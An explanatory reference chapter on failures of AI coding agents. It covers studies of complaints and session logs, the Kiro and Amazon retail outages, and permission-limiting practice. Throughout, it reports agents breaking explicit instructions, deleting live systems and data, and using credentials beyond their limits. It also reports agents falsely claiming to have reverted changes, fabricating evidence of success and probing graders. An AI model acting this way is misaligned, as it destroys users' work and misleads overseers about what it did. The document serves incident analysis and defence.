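Bug fixing and setup or configuration together account for over 65% of the incidents. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk grows with an agent's power to change things, and recommend tighter limits for these tasks. But developers may use agents more often to fix bugs, and Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that complaints don't show how often each type of task fails. The severity figures support their argument only slightly. Of the bug-fixing failures, 65.1% were high or critical, as were 68.4% of the setup failures, compared with 59.6% overall. They also contrast these tasks with "read-only" ones such as optimisation, although an agent has to change code to optimise it. Tighter limits for risky tasks may still be sensible, but the better reason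 for them is what a mistaken command could destroy.

The study's account of causes is its weakest part. It attributes 244 incidents to "instruction prioritisation failure", 141 to blindness to security risks, 136 to false beliefs about the system, 134 to misconfigured tools and APIs, and 122 to shortcuts that only appear to solve the problem. These labels also overlap. The first mostly restates that the agent broke an instruction. Al Hasan and Biswas explain it by the model's attention mechanism, which nobody can observe in a GitHub issue. Some of the evidence comes from agents' confessions, such as "I was taking shortcuts by commenting out code", which, like the PocketOS confession, are weak evidence of what produced the behaviour.

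Al Hasan and Biswas attributed nine of 15 incidents to the model and six to the harness, the software around the model. With so few cases, the model's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 80%. The sample also leans toward model failures, because they had already excluded six frameworks whose problems were mostly at the tool level. They call the result preliminary, and it should not guide a decision about whether to change the model or the harness.

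### Coding one report

Issue 8549 on the Claude Code tracker, which Al Hasan and Biswas quote, shows how much the classification and counting of failures depend on the definitions. In September 2025, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live application on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs code on Cloudflare's servers. The instruction was "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." According to the developer, the agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then said it had reversed the change when it had not. It also added a software library without checking that Cloudflare supported it, and pushed the code without the developer's verification. The production system crashed, and the developer had to roll it back.

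| Field | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement | Direct action | The agent pushed the code without the user's verification |
| Task | Bug fixing, tentatively | The developer asked for a patch, which could also have been a new feature |
| Risk types | Constraint violation, deception, possibly API misuse | The forbidden edit, the false report and the incompatible library |
| Impact | System degradation | Production stopped; no data loss reported |
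| Severity | 4 | A rollback restored service, but debugging took hours |
| Cause | Incompatible library for the crash; unknown for the forbidden edit | The report has the error message but no full session record |

Al Hasan and Biswas use this issue as an example of both constraint violation and deception, and the other codes come from applying their definitions. Two of the labels are debatable. The agent said that a comparison of the files showed no changes, which is deception if it only made the claim but fabrication if it printed an invented comparison. Pushing the code might also count as authorisation bypass. The formal definition requires the agent to get around an access control, and the report doesn't mention one, but elsewhere Al Hasan and Biswas include commands run without the user's verification.

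Jarmak's question changes the classification more. It makes the unchecked library the primary label for the production outage, because the incompatible library would have crashed production even if the agent had left the configuration file alone. The broken instruction is the most striking part of the report, but it explains why the system first failed to start rather than the outage. A rule that locked existing files would have prevented that first failure, and a test in a copy of Cloudflare's environment would probably have caught the incompatible library.

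### Studies that include ordinary work

Complaints leave out the sessions that went well, but three other studies include them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 trajectories, the step-by-step records of agents attempting test tasks from a command line. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents broken servers and databases to repair.

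| Study | Unit | What only this study can show | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | A complaint | Severe harm that users chose to report | Everything nobody reported |
| Tang and colleagues | An episode in a real session | How often developers have to correct agents | Damage that the developer never mentions in the chat |
| Zhao and colleagues | A test run | The step at which a run goes wrong | Real users, real data and lasting harm |
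| Gao and colleagues | An attempted repair | The state of the system after the agent stops | Tasks outside its set of 12 |

### What developers correct

Tang and colleagues studied sessions from 1,639 public code repositories, where developers had chosen to publish their logs between September 2024 and April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent's work. A second pass reduced the 29,896 candidates to 16,118 by removing those that the conversation didn't support. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

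Broken instructions are again the most common failure, at 38.33% of episodes, followed by misread intentions (26.95%) and inaccurate reports of the agent's own work (22.58%). The share of broken instructions is close to the 40.4% in the GitHub complaints, but the label here covers much milder events, such as an agent that keeps asking for confirmation after the user told it to stop. Both studies depend on people noticing a failure and writing about it, and a broken instruction is easier to notice than a subtle wrong assumption.

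The two studies differ sharply on severity. In the sessions, 90.5% of episodes led only to lost effort or trust, and 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Another 11 episodes (0.07%), or about one for every 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse. The Cloudflare incident, rated severity 4 as a complaint, might count as easily reversed on the session study's scale because a rollback fixed it.

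The figure of 11 is uncertain because the model that assigned the severity labels matched the experts' labels in only 64% of a test sample. If just 1% of the 1,361 "easily reversed" episodes were hard to reverse, the total would more than double. People who publish their sessions may also work on production systems less often than professional teams do. The 11 cases are still informative about where serious damage occurs. Five affected outside systems and four the wider project, while only one was confined to code or the current task. In most of the 11 cases, the agent crossed an explicit limit, for example by finalising a release without confirmation or by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work.

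Among episodes in which agents caused damage, the damage reached outside systems in 7.82% of those involving command-line agents, compared with 1.60% of those involving agents in code editors. The tools and tasks also differed, so the command line itself may not be the reason. Where the log showed that a problem had been resolved, the agent had corrected itself in only 3% of cases, and in 91% it acted after the developer objected. Tang and colleagues infer that the low rate of lasting damage depends partly on developers watching, so such damage may be more common when agents work unattended.

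Tang and colleagues marked the cause as impossible to determine in 26.85% of episodes, even with the full conversation to read. Two human coders agreed on the cause only 65% of the time. A GitHub complaint usually contains less evidence than a session log, so a codebook for incident reports should also include "unknown" as a cause.

### When a failure begins

Zhao and colleagues ran seven models in three harnesses on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line exercises with automatic tests. Of the 1,794 complete runs, 1,184 failed. For each failed run, annotators marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

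The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. Half were beyond recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign typically came around step 16. The median time between the error and the point of no return was one step. This is shorter than the gap between steps 7 and 12 suggests because the runs varied widely. The error put 39% of them beyond recovery immediately, while 239 remained recoverable for more than ten steps.

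In one run, a command to enter a project folder failed without printing an error. The agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong folder. The mistake happened at step 2, but Git did not report a problem until step 23. An investigator who started from Git's message and looked back only a few steps would miss the cause.

The timings do not transfer directly to production. "Beyond recovery" means that the agent did not recover in that run, though a person could still have fixed the folder in a minute. When an agent deletes the only copy of a database, the decisive error and the point of no return are the same step.

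The causes are more useful, because annotators could compare each decision with the information the agent had received. In 57.9% of the failed runs, the agent ignored, forgot or misread available information. A lack of knowledge or skill explained 32.8%. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was an unchecked assumption about the task or environment, like the ones behind the DataTalks.Club and `$HOME` deletions. Annotators agreed closely on causes, with a kappa of 0.83, but Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted the labels before they began, and a shared draft can increase agreement. Human review was necessary, because the best automated method found the decisive step in only 14.2% of failures in work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that Jarmak cites.

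Agents claimed success with fabricated evidence in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after the point of no return, so a false report of success is a reason to search the earlier steps for the original error. At least one error also occurred in 71% of successful runs, so the presence of errors does not distinguish failed runs. Before the point of no return, agents responded to an error signal in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones.

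### What remains after a repair

InfraBench tests work that is closer to running a production service. Gao and colleagues gave 18 combinations of model and harness three attempts at each of 12 tasks, such as recovering a database or restoring a storage cluster. The agents had full administrator rights on freshly built systems. Automatic checks then examined the state of those systems after the agents had finished.

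Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would survive a restart, and 38.9% of those on cleanup. Each group of checks covers different tasks, so the percentages can't be read as successive stages of the same repairs. All the cleanup checks come from two tasks, and on one of them agents passed 1 of 54 because they almost never removed the marker that showed an incident as open. The cleanup figure therefore may not hold for other tasks, but it does show that checking only whether the service is back can miss unfinished work.

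Gao and colleagues also had a language model check the agents' commands for danger. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, and 22 of those were attempts to inspect the grading system. Only three were destructive file operations, including the deletion of live database copies that the agent was supposed to repair. The review was incomplete, so 27 is a minimum.

The results on one task suggest a larger gap in this method. The agent had to recover an SQLite database from its write-ahead log, a file of recent changes. Opening the database before copying that file could cause SQLite to discard the data needed for the recovery. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations made this mistake in at least one attempt. Because opening a database looks harmless, a reviewer who searches the agent's command log for commands like `rm -rf` will not notice the mistake. Finding this kind of failure requires comparing the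 data before and after the agent runs.

### Do newer models fail less?

Newer models complete more of these repairs. On InfraBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.6% and Sonnet 5 scored 77.2%, and perfect attempts rose from 13 to 23 out of 36. Both ran in Claude Code, so the model probably accounts for much of the difference. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored only 3.4 points higher than 3.5 Flash, a gain too small to mean much with 12 tasks. Newer models sometimes did worse. On one storage task, Opus 4.8 was perfect in all three attempts, while the newer Opus 5 averaged 0.47 out of 1. Every combination of model and harness left some cleanup undone.

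Deployers should look at task completion and destructive actions separately, because a model that completes more tasks does not necessarily destroy less. For example, two of the three destructive commands that the InfraBench review flagged came from Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ranked eighth of 18 models. Three commands are too few to rank models by safety, and the logs for several other models were incomplete.

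In session logs, Tang and colleagues found that the number of problems per user message fell significantly between February 2025 and April 2026. Broken instructions and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the remaining problems, but they did not necessarily become more frequent. For example, if problems fell from 10 to 6 per 100 messages while the share of broken instructions rose from 35% to 45%, broken instructions would still fall from 3.5 to 2.7 per 100 messages. Better models are only one possible explanation for the overall decline, because the logs rarely identify the model and the mix of tools and users changed during the period.

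GitHub complaints are even harder to interpret. Al Hasan and Biswas counted 47 risk labels in June 2025 and 182 in August, but without a count of runs, these totals can't show the failure rate. Complaints about contextual forgetting fell from 22 in September to 5 the following January. Larger context windows might explain the decline, though the reports do not consistently include the model version.

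AI companies have begun to test for destructive behaviour directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the session. OpenAI trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, rewarded it for leaving those edits in place, and created a test of whether it preserves a user's changes. A model could pass this test and still delete a home directory because it misunderstood what `$HOME` referred to. A few months later, users of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol reported that kind of loss. Vaughan notes that all the Sol deletions reported by July happened in full-access mode, so the settings users chose may have contributed as much as the change of model.

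For GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face attack. It gives the model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model acts beyond the target it has permission to act on. Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. This is the clearest improvement between two generations, and it involves the kind of workaround that led to several real deletions. But OpenAI designed the test around a known failure, ran Sol without its production safeguards, and does not say whether Astra ran under the same conditions. OpenAI also reports in Astra's system card that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic browsing and workplace tests.

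The meaning of a 0% score also depends on the number of trials. When a test of *n* independent runs produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With 100 clean runs, that is 3%. A tester would need about 5,700 clean runs to rule out a rate above one in 1,900, which is roughly the rate of hard-to-reverse damage in the session logs.

A deployer can make a more relevant comparison by running the old and new models on the same tasks in a disposable copy of its own system, with the same harness and permissions. The tasks should include the known traps: a missing state file, a settings file that points to the wrong database, and a folder link that leads outside the project. After each run, a script can check whether data outside the task has changed, regardless of what the agent reports.

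## Assigning the cause: user error, agent error or both

The cause is often the hardest part of an incident record to fill in, even for researchers with nothing at stake. After a public outage, the company that ran the agent may have a stake in the answer because it also sells the agent. Amazon was in that position twice in early 2026, when it publicly disputed Financial Times (FT) reports linking its AI tools to outages.

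### The Kiro outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells to developers and uses itself. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let Kiro change a system that customers used. Four people familiar with the matter told the FT that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays this account and reports that AWS gave its AI tools the same access as the person operating them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

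Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved but disputes that it caused the outage. In a February 2026 statement, Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same issue. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

Amazon also describes the event as small, saying that it stopped only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon calls the interruption brief but does not say how long it lasted, so it does not directly contradict the figure of 13 hours. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that "one region" understates the outage, because AWS's whole mainland China partition lost the service. Amazon told The Decoder that the outage affected one of its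 two regions there. Both descriptions could be accurate if one region provides Cost Explorer for the other.

The two sides also disagree about a second event. Amazon employees told the FT that another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in a separate recent outage. A senior AWS employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. In its statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened in another part of Amazon. An investigator should therefore record one AWS outage and one event elsewhere in the company. Little is known about the second event, and even its date is unclear. A Reuters report in The Standard puts both outages in December, while The Decoder says only that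 the second occurred in recent months.

Shorter retellings can introduce claims that neither the FT nor Amazon made. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), a machine-written database entry, describes "unauthorized changes" and a malfunction. But the FT reported that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and Amazon said the role permitted them. Perhaps nobody approved this particular deletion, but only the approval record could confirm that.

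### The retail outages of March 2026

The other dispute concerns Amazon's shopping site, which had four high-severity incidents in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in one of them, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. Amazon executives reviewed the outages at a meeting the following Tuesday. Fortune reports that CNBC and the FT both saw internal documents citing "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before the meeting.

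Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. By its account, an engineer in that one incident followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If that is right, the incident should be classified as advice rather than shipped code or direct action.

The internal note and Amazon's reply may both be accurate. According to Roytburg, the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's reply covers outages within about a week. "Gen-AI assisted changes" is also broader than "AI-written code", because it can include changes a person made on an AI tool's advice. Removing the reference could have corrected an error or hidden an embarrassing finding. To determine which, an investigator would need to know who removed it, why, and which incidents it covered.

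Reports about new approval rules conflict too. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that the briefing note required a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Tom's Hardware attributes a similar rule to Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon denied those engineers need such approval, and in its own statement Amazon says it is false that there are new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

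Amazon may still have tightened its approval process. Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shopping site, according to CNBC's reporting, which Roytburg cites. NDTV, citing Business Insider, then described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that requires engineers to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. NDTV does not describe these requirements as limited to AI-assisted changes, so Amazon could have introduced them without creating a special rule for engineers who use AI.

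### The case for each explanation

Amazon's best argument is that a role with too many permissions is dangerous regardless of who or what uses it. An engineer who mistyped a name, a faulty script or an intruder with a stolen password could have deleted the same environment. Correcting the role protects against all of them, whereas replacing Kiro with a better agent would leave the excess permissions in place. Amazon adds that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. If so, a person chose either to approve the deletion or to change the setting.

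The case against Amazon is that the role allowed many actions and did not require a deletion, but Kiro, according to the FT, chose to delete. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error but points out that an AI agent made this one. A company that gives an agent its operator's full permissions should expect some customers to grant operators more than they need, and the agent has to behave acceptably when they do.

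Two other arguments against Amazon carry less weight. The Decoder finds it hard to reconcile "user error" with the fact that AWS made peer review mandatory only after the outage. But a company might require peer review after an engineer's mistake as readily as after an agent's. Quinn points to Amazon's defensiveness. Amazon published two rebuttals of the FT in three weeks, and Quinn cannot recall AWS demanding corrections to coverage of a routine outage. Amazon sells Kiro and benefits if people blame the user, so its account needs independent confirmation, but this motive does not show that the account is wrong.

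Amazon says that a person *could* have caused the outage, but judging the agent requires knowing how likely a person would have been to do so. Suppose engineers and agents each carry out 10,000 repairs with the same excessive permissions, and the engineers wrongly delete one environment while the agents wrongly delete 20. A person could still make the same mistake, but the agents would be 20 times as likely to make it. Amazon told the FT that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public statements include no counts of mistakes.

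Three questions can make the disagreement about the cause more precise: would a careful engineer with the same access have taken the same action, would another agent have taken it, and would narrower access have prevented it?

### Would a careful engineer have done it?

People with legitimate access sometimes destroy production data. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts code for software teams, deleted about 300 GB from the company's main database. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes a primary database server, which handled all requests, and a secondary, which kept a copy. At about 23:00 UTC, heavy load caused the copying to fail. To restart it, engineers had to empty the secondary's data folder and run a program called `pg_basebackup`, which hung without a useful message.

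The engineers changed several settings and tried again, without success. One of them suspected that earlier attempts had left files behind and wiped the data folder again, this time on the primary server by mistake. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two, but most of the damage was done. A colleague who was absent that night later explained that `pg_basebackup` normally prints nothing while it waits for the primary to start sending data. Neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's documentation made this clear. InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) also lists the engineer's fatigue as a factor.

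The GitLab incident involved an obstacle, a plausible but wrong explanation, and a cleanup command run on the wrong target, so a reader who didn't know that a person typed the commands might mistake it for an agent incident. It supports Amazon's general point that such accidents can happen without AI.

The GitLab incident is weaker evidence that an engineer would have made Kiro's mistake. GitLab's engineer carried out an accepted step in a repair procedure, but on the wrong server. In the FT's account, Kiro deleted a live environment as the repair itself. Many engineers would hesitate to delete a system customers were using, or would ask a colleague first. If Kiro misidentified the environment as a disposable test copy, however, its mistake would closely resemble the GitLab engineer's.

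Quinn says, without giving a source, that Kiro's action was a teardown and replacement in CloudFormation, AWS's tool for defining infrastructure in code. Like Terraform, CloudFormation cannot change some properties of a resource in place, so it has to delete the resource and create a new one. If that happened here, the agent might have requested what looked like an ordinary update, and an engineer who skipped the preview could easily have done the same.

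An investigator can test whether engineers would have acted as the agent did by giving several of them the original task, the same access and the information that was in the agent's prompt, without telling them the outcome. Each engineer writes down the next command they would run. If they avoid the deletion only because they remember from experience that the environment is live, the missing information is a contributing factor, and a label or a note in the project files might prevent a repeat.

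For the retail outage, the investigator would ask whether a careful engineer would have followed the advice. One group of engineers could read the outdated wiki page and another only the AI tool's answer. If both groups make the same mistake, the page is the main problem. If those who read the page notice that it is years old, the tool contributed by leaving out the page's age.

### Would another agent have done it?

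This test helps to separate a weakness of one product from a problem that would affect any agent in the same position. An investigator can give Kiro the original task and permissions 20 times in a disposable copy of the environment, then do the same with a different agent. If Kiro deletes the environment in six runs and the other agent in none, something about Kiro probably matters, because a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. If both agents often delete the environment, the investigator should look at what the runs had in common, such as the wording of the task or a missing label.

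If neither agent deletes anything, the result is harder to interpret, because the original deletion may have been rare or the copy may lack whatever led to it. Even 20 runs without a deletion are compatible with a true deletion rate of up to about 14%.

Switching agents usually changes both the model and the harness, so the investigator also has to change them one at a time. The name "Kiro" does not identify the model. By August 2026, Kiro offered models from Anthropic, OpenAI and several Chinese developers (Somarouthu, 2026, *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*). The investigator therefore needs to know which model produced the request in December.

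Nobody has published such a comparison for the Kiro outage, and outsiders could hardly run one, because reconstructing an incident can require the same model version and runtime environment, and sometimes the harness code (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). Amazon has these or can obtain them. The public evidence is only indirect. Cursor and Claude Code both carried out destructive requests in the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club incidents, so Kiro is not the only agent that takes this kind of action. But those cases do not show how often either agent would have deleted the AWS environment.

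The cause of the retail incident would be easier to test. If several AI tools read the same wiki page and give the same bad advice, correcting the page will help more than switching tools. If only one tool gives that advice, its developers should find out how it inferred it from the page.

### Would narrower access have prevented it?

By Amazon's account, narrower access would have prevented the Kiro outage. AWS would have refused the agent's request to delete the environment if the engineer's role had not included that permission. The agent could then have deleted it only by finding another credential, as the PocketOS agent did.

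The answer also depends on whether the agent could still have done its job with narrower access. An agent that only diagnoses problems rarely needs to change anything. Somarouthu, a developer on the team that runs Kiro's own servers, describes an agent that investigates production alarms with read-only access to AWS accounts. In 96.9% of its tool calls it only reads data, and an on-call engineer decides what to do with its findings. Under that arrangement, the December agent could have recommended deleting the environment, but a person would have had to delete it. But the engineers in December had asked for changes, and some repairs require deletion. For those repairs, narrower access would have meant a role that could delete specific components but not the whole environment.

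GitLab's engineer also needed permission to delete, because the data folder on the secondary server had to be emptied. A credential that worked only on the secondary would have prevented the accident, but it would have been awkward to use that night because the team had also been changing settings to make the primary accept the connection. GitLab decided to make the two servers easier to tell apart and to improve recovery rather than forbid commands, reasoning that a safer version of `rm` would not protect against disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data.

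Amazon says its systems allowed a user error in the retail outage "to have broader impact than it should have". This suggests that limiting how far one change could spread would have reduced the damage, even if the engineer had still followed the bad advice.

Better access controls would have prevented nearly every deletion, because an agent cannot delete something it has no access to. Showing that they would have prevented an incident identifies an effective fix but does not rule out other causes. Amazon's argument goes wrong when it infers "not AI" from the fact that better access controls would have prevented the incident.

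### System, contextual and cognitive factors

Ezell and colleagues offer a scheme that leaves room for several causes. It draws on methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, in which investigators trace an accident from an individual's mistake back to the conditions and organisational decisions behind it. They divide the causes of agent incidents into three categories:

- System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training and feedback data, the methods used to train it, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and its scaffolding, which is roughly what this reference calls the harness.
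- Contextual factors belong to the particular task and setting. They include unclear instructions, faulty or overly powerful tools, and missing, outdated or malicious information.
- Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent does with its inputs. It can fail in observation, understanding, decision-making or the execution of an action.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate cognitive errors with an agent that adds Stripe payments to a website. The agent might overlook existing code (observation) or fail to realise that a subscription requires repeated billing (understanding). It might also build its own card form although Stripe provides a safer one (decision-making), or leave out the code that handles errors (execution). They stress that these terms describe observable flaws in outputs and behaviour and do not imply a human-like mind.

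System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which come last in the causal chain. In the retail incident, the outdated wiki is a contextual factor and the tool's faulty inference from it is a cognitive error. The engineer's decision to follow the advice has no obvious place in the scheme, which classifies causes on the agent's side.

The table applies the scheme to Kiro. Several entries are hypotheses, since neither the session record nor Amazon's internal postmortem is public.

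| Category | Possible factor | Public evidence | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The harness let the deletion proceed without effective approval | Amazon says Kiro asks by default | Permission settings and approval log |
| System | Training or standing instructions favoured rebuilding over a smaller repair | None | System prompt, model version and repeated runs |
| Contextual | The role allowed more than the task needed | Amazon says so | The role's permissions on the day |
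| Contextual | The task was vague, or nothing marked the environment as live | None | The engineer's prompt and the tools' output |
| Cognitive (understanding) | The agent took a live environment for a disposable one | None | Text and commands before the deletion |
| Cognitive (decision-making) | The agent had evidence that the environment was live but did not properly consider alternatives | The FT's account is compatible with this | Text and commands before the deletion |

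The deletion apparently worked as requested, so nothing suggests an execution error. The two cognitive hypotheses call for different repairs. A clear production label might help an agent that mistook the environment for a test copy, but it would do little for one that already had that information and still chose deletion. Ezell and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty about EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by hiding instructions in an email. They could not tell from public information whether Copilot mistook the malicious instructions for a user's request or recognized the difference and complied anyway.

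The scheme also has weaknesses when applied to this dispute. Its discussion of tools includes "excessive tool access", the factor that Amazon blames, but the checklist in its appendix omits it, so an investigator working only from the checklist could miss it. The scheme also has no natural place for the missing second approver. The aviation system that Ezell and colleagues cite has separate levels for supervision and organisational influences, which an investigator could add to the agent scheme. Ezell and colleagues say their lists are not exhaustive. They demonstrate the scheme on one case but do not measure whether different investigators would classify an incident the same way.

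Ezell and colleagues also acknowledge that the line between system and contextual factors can blur. Kiro's inherited permissions, for example, are part of the system if Amazon designed its tools to act with the operator's full access, and part of the context if one AWS team chose that arrangement. The researchers advise using whichever category best helps to identify a fix. A factor can also go in both.

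### How the label affects the repair

Amazon and its critics can both be right about what contributed to the Kiro outage. If the published facts are accurate, either a role with narrower permissions or a different choice by the agent would have prevented it, and a second person might also have stopped it. The "misconfigured access controls" were therefore a contributing factor, but they don't show that the cause was "not AI." An explanation that blames the AI and leaves out the role's permissions is also incomplete.

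The retail case has the same structure. In its statement, Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" but also described an engineer acting on an AI tool's inaccurate advice. Without that advice, the engineer might not have made the change, though they might have read the same wrong information in the wiki. The old wiki page, the tool's inference, the engineer's decision and the systems that let the error spread may all have contributed.

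A single label directs the repair to one team and can leave the other conditions in place:

| Label | Who has to act | Likely repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| User error | The engineer's team | Training or a second reviewer | The excess permissions and the agent's behaviour |
| Misconfigured access | Whoever manages roles | Remove unneeded permissions | Similar choices by the agent wherever deletion is allowed |
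| Agent error | Kiro's developers or the model's vendor | Change how the agent handles destructive repairs | The same risk from people and scripts |
| Outdated information | The owner of the wiki | Correct or remove the page | Other old pages, and tools that do not check dates |

Amazon's known fixes mostly match the causes it named. After the December outage, it introduced mandatory peer review for production access and staff training. After the retail incident, it updated its internal guidance. It has not publicly mentioned any change to Kiro. The cause also matters to outside customers, because Amazon sells Kiro as well as using it. If the fault lies only in access controls, each customer has to check its own access roles, whereas Amazon can fix the problem for everyone if Kiro deletes things too readily.

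Calling an incident "user error" can hide how much engineer time peer review takes. Quinn objects that peer review depends on the engineers Amazon has been laying off. Roytburg puts the corporate job cuts at about 14,000 in October 2025 and 16,000 the following January. These totals don't show whether the affected teams lack reviewers, but an investigator should check that someone has time to do the reviews before accepting them as a fix.

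GitLab's postmortem shows that the cause an investigator assigns depends on where they stop asking why. It used the "5 Whys", a technique in which each answer prompts another "why?". The site was down because an engineer had deleted the wrong folder. The engineer was emptying a folder because copying had stopped after a surge in load. Part of the surge came from a job removing a GitLab employee's account, because a troll had reported the employee for abuse. An investigator who stopped at the first answer would recommend retraining the engineer, while one who followed the chain to its end would recommend better handling of abuse reports, though neither change would have restored the database.

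GitLab therefore asked a separate chain of questions about the slow recovery. Its regular backups had been failing because the backup program was version 9.2 while the database was version 9.6. The receiving mail server had rejected the warning emails. The team had not switched on Azure disk snapshots for the database servers because it assumed its other backups were sufficient. The best remaining copy was one an engineer had made by hand for unrelated tests about six hours before the deletion. Copying it back took around 18 hours, and GitLab permanently lost changes affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

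Those conditions would have been the same if an agent had typed the command. If GitLab had simply blamed the engineer, or if a company today blamed its agent, the investigation might have left the backups broken. Conversely, in a blameless review of a human error, reviewers would normally ask why the deletion seemed reasonable at the time. Amazon's "not AI" explanation discourages the same question about Kiro, although the answer could be as ordinary as a misleading name or a missing label.

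A sentence listing each established condition is a better entry in the cause field. For Kiro, it might read: "An agent with permission to make changes deleted a live environment; the engineer's role allowed the deletion, and no second person had to approve it." Each condition then needs someone responsible for changing it. GitLab found that nobody had regularly tested its backups because nobody was responsible for the task, and its list of 15 repairs included assigning an owner for data durability.

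## Limiting what an agent can reach and destroy

Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on a role that allowed too much, and many other deployers also give their agents overly broad roles. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed, and a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. Neither figure is specific to agents, but agents often inherit the same credentials.

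A deployer can reduce the blast radius in eight steps:

1. List every credential, path and service the agent can use.
2. Separate production from development.
3. Issue narrow credentials that expire.
4. Separate the right to read from the right to delete.
5. Cap the number and rate of changes.
6. Delay permanent deletion.
7. Keep backups under an identity the agent cannot use.
8. Rehearse the restore.

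The list comes first because narrowing one token achieves little if the agent can find another.

### Listing what the agent can use

An agent's settings page shows only part of its access. Parkinson and colleagues define effective authority as every operation the agent can cause on any resource, whether directly or through a credential or tool it can reach. To find it, someone logs in to the user account that runs the agent and searches from there, usually through environment variables, settings files such as `.env`, saved cloud logins, tokens stored inside connected tools, and folder links that lead out of the project.

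The next step is to find out from the issuing service what each credential allows, and then to test this by trying to delete a disposable database or folder. Documentation may be unclear about these permissions. Railway's, for example, was unclear about whether tokens inherit their user's role.

One common type of GitHub token gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the token's owner can access. If the owner can access 50 repositories, that is roughly 2,000 combinations of tool and repository. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent asked to summarise the open issues in one repository needs two read-only tools there.

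The search may take a small team an afternoon, but someone has to repeat it because the list is out of date as soon as a developer saves another token. The search would have found the domain token at PocketOS and the 614 junctions in the 48,000-file case. A rule in the prompt is no substitute because, as Jarmak notes, a warning doesn't remove any of the agent's capabilities.

### Separating production from development

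The development environment should have no access to the production system, but it evidently did in the 87-table case and when Sol's tests emptied Bruno Lemos's database. Keeping production passwords off the development machine and having the production database refuse connections from it would have prevented both incidents. With both barriers in place, one misplaced password does no harm. To check them, someone can try to connect to production from the agent's environment, and the attempt should fail.

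On a single computer, the equivalent is a container or virtual machine that holds only the project. Willison (2025) quotes the command Claude Code used to delete most of a user's Mac, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items look like ordinary project folders, but the last is the user's home directory. Inside a container, the same command would have removed the container's home directory, which is easy to recreate. OpenAI's Codex restricts edits to the project folder by default, and all the Sol deletions reported by July happened in full-access mode.

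Restrictions on which files an agent can reach have to apply to each file's real location. In the 48,000-file case, the developer gave his agent a separate copy, but junctions (links to other directories) in the copy led back to the originals.

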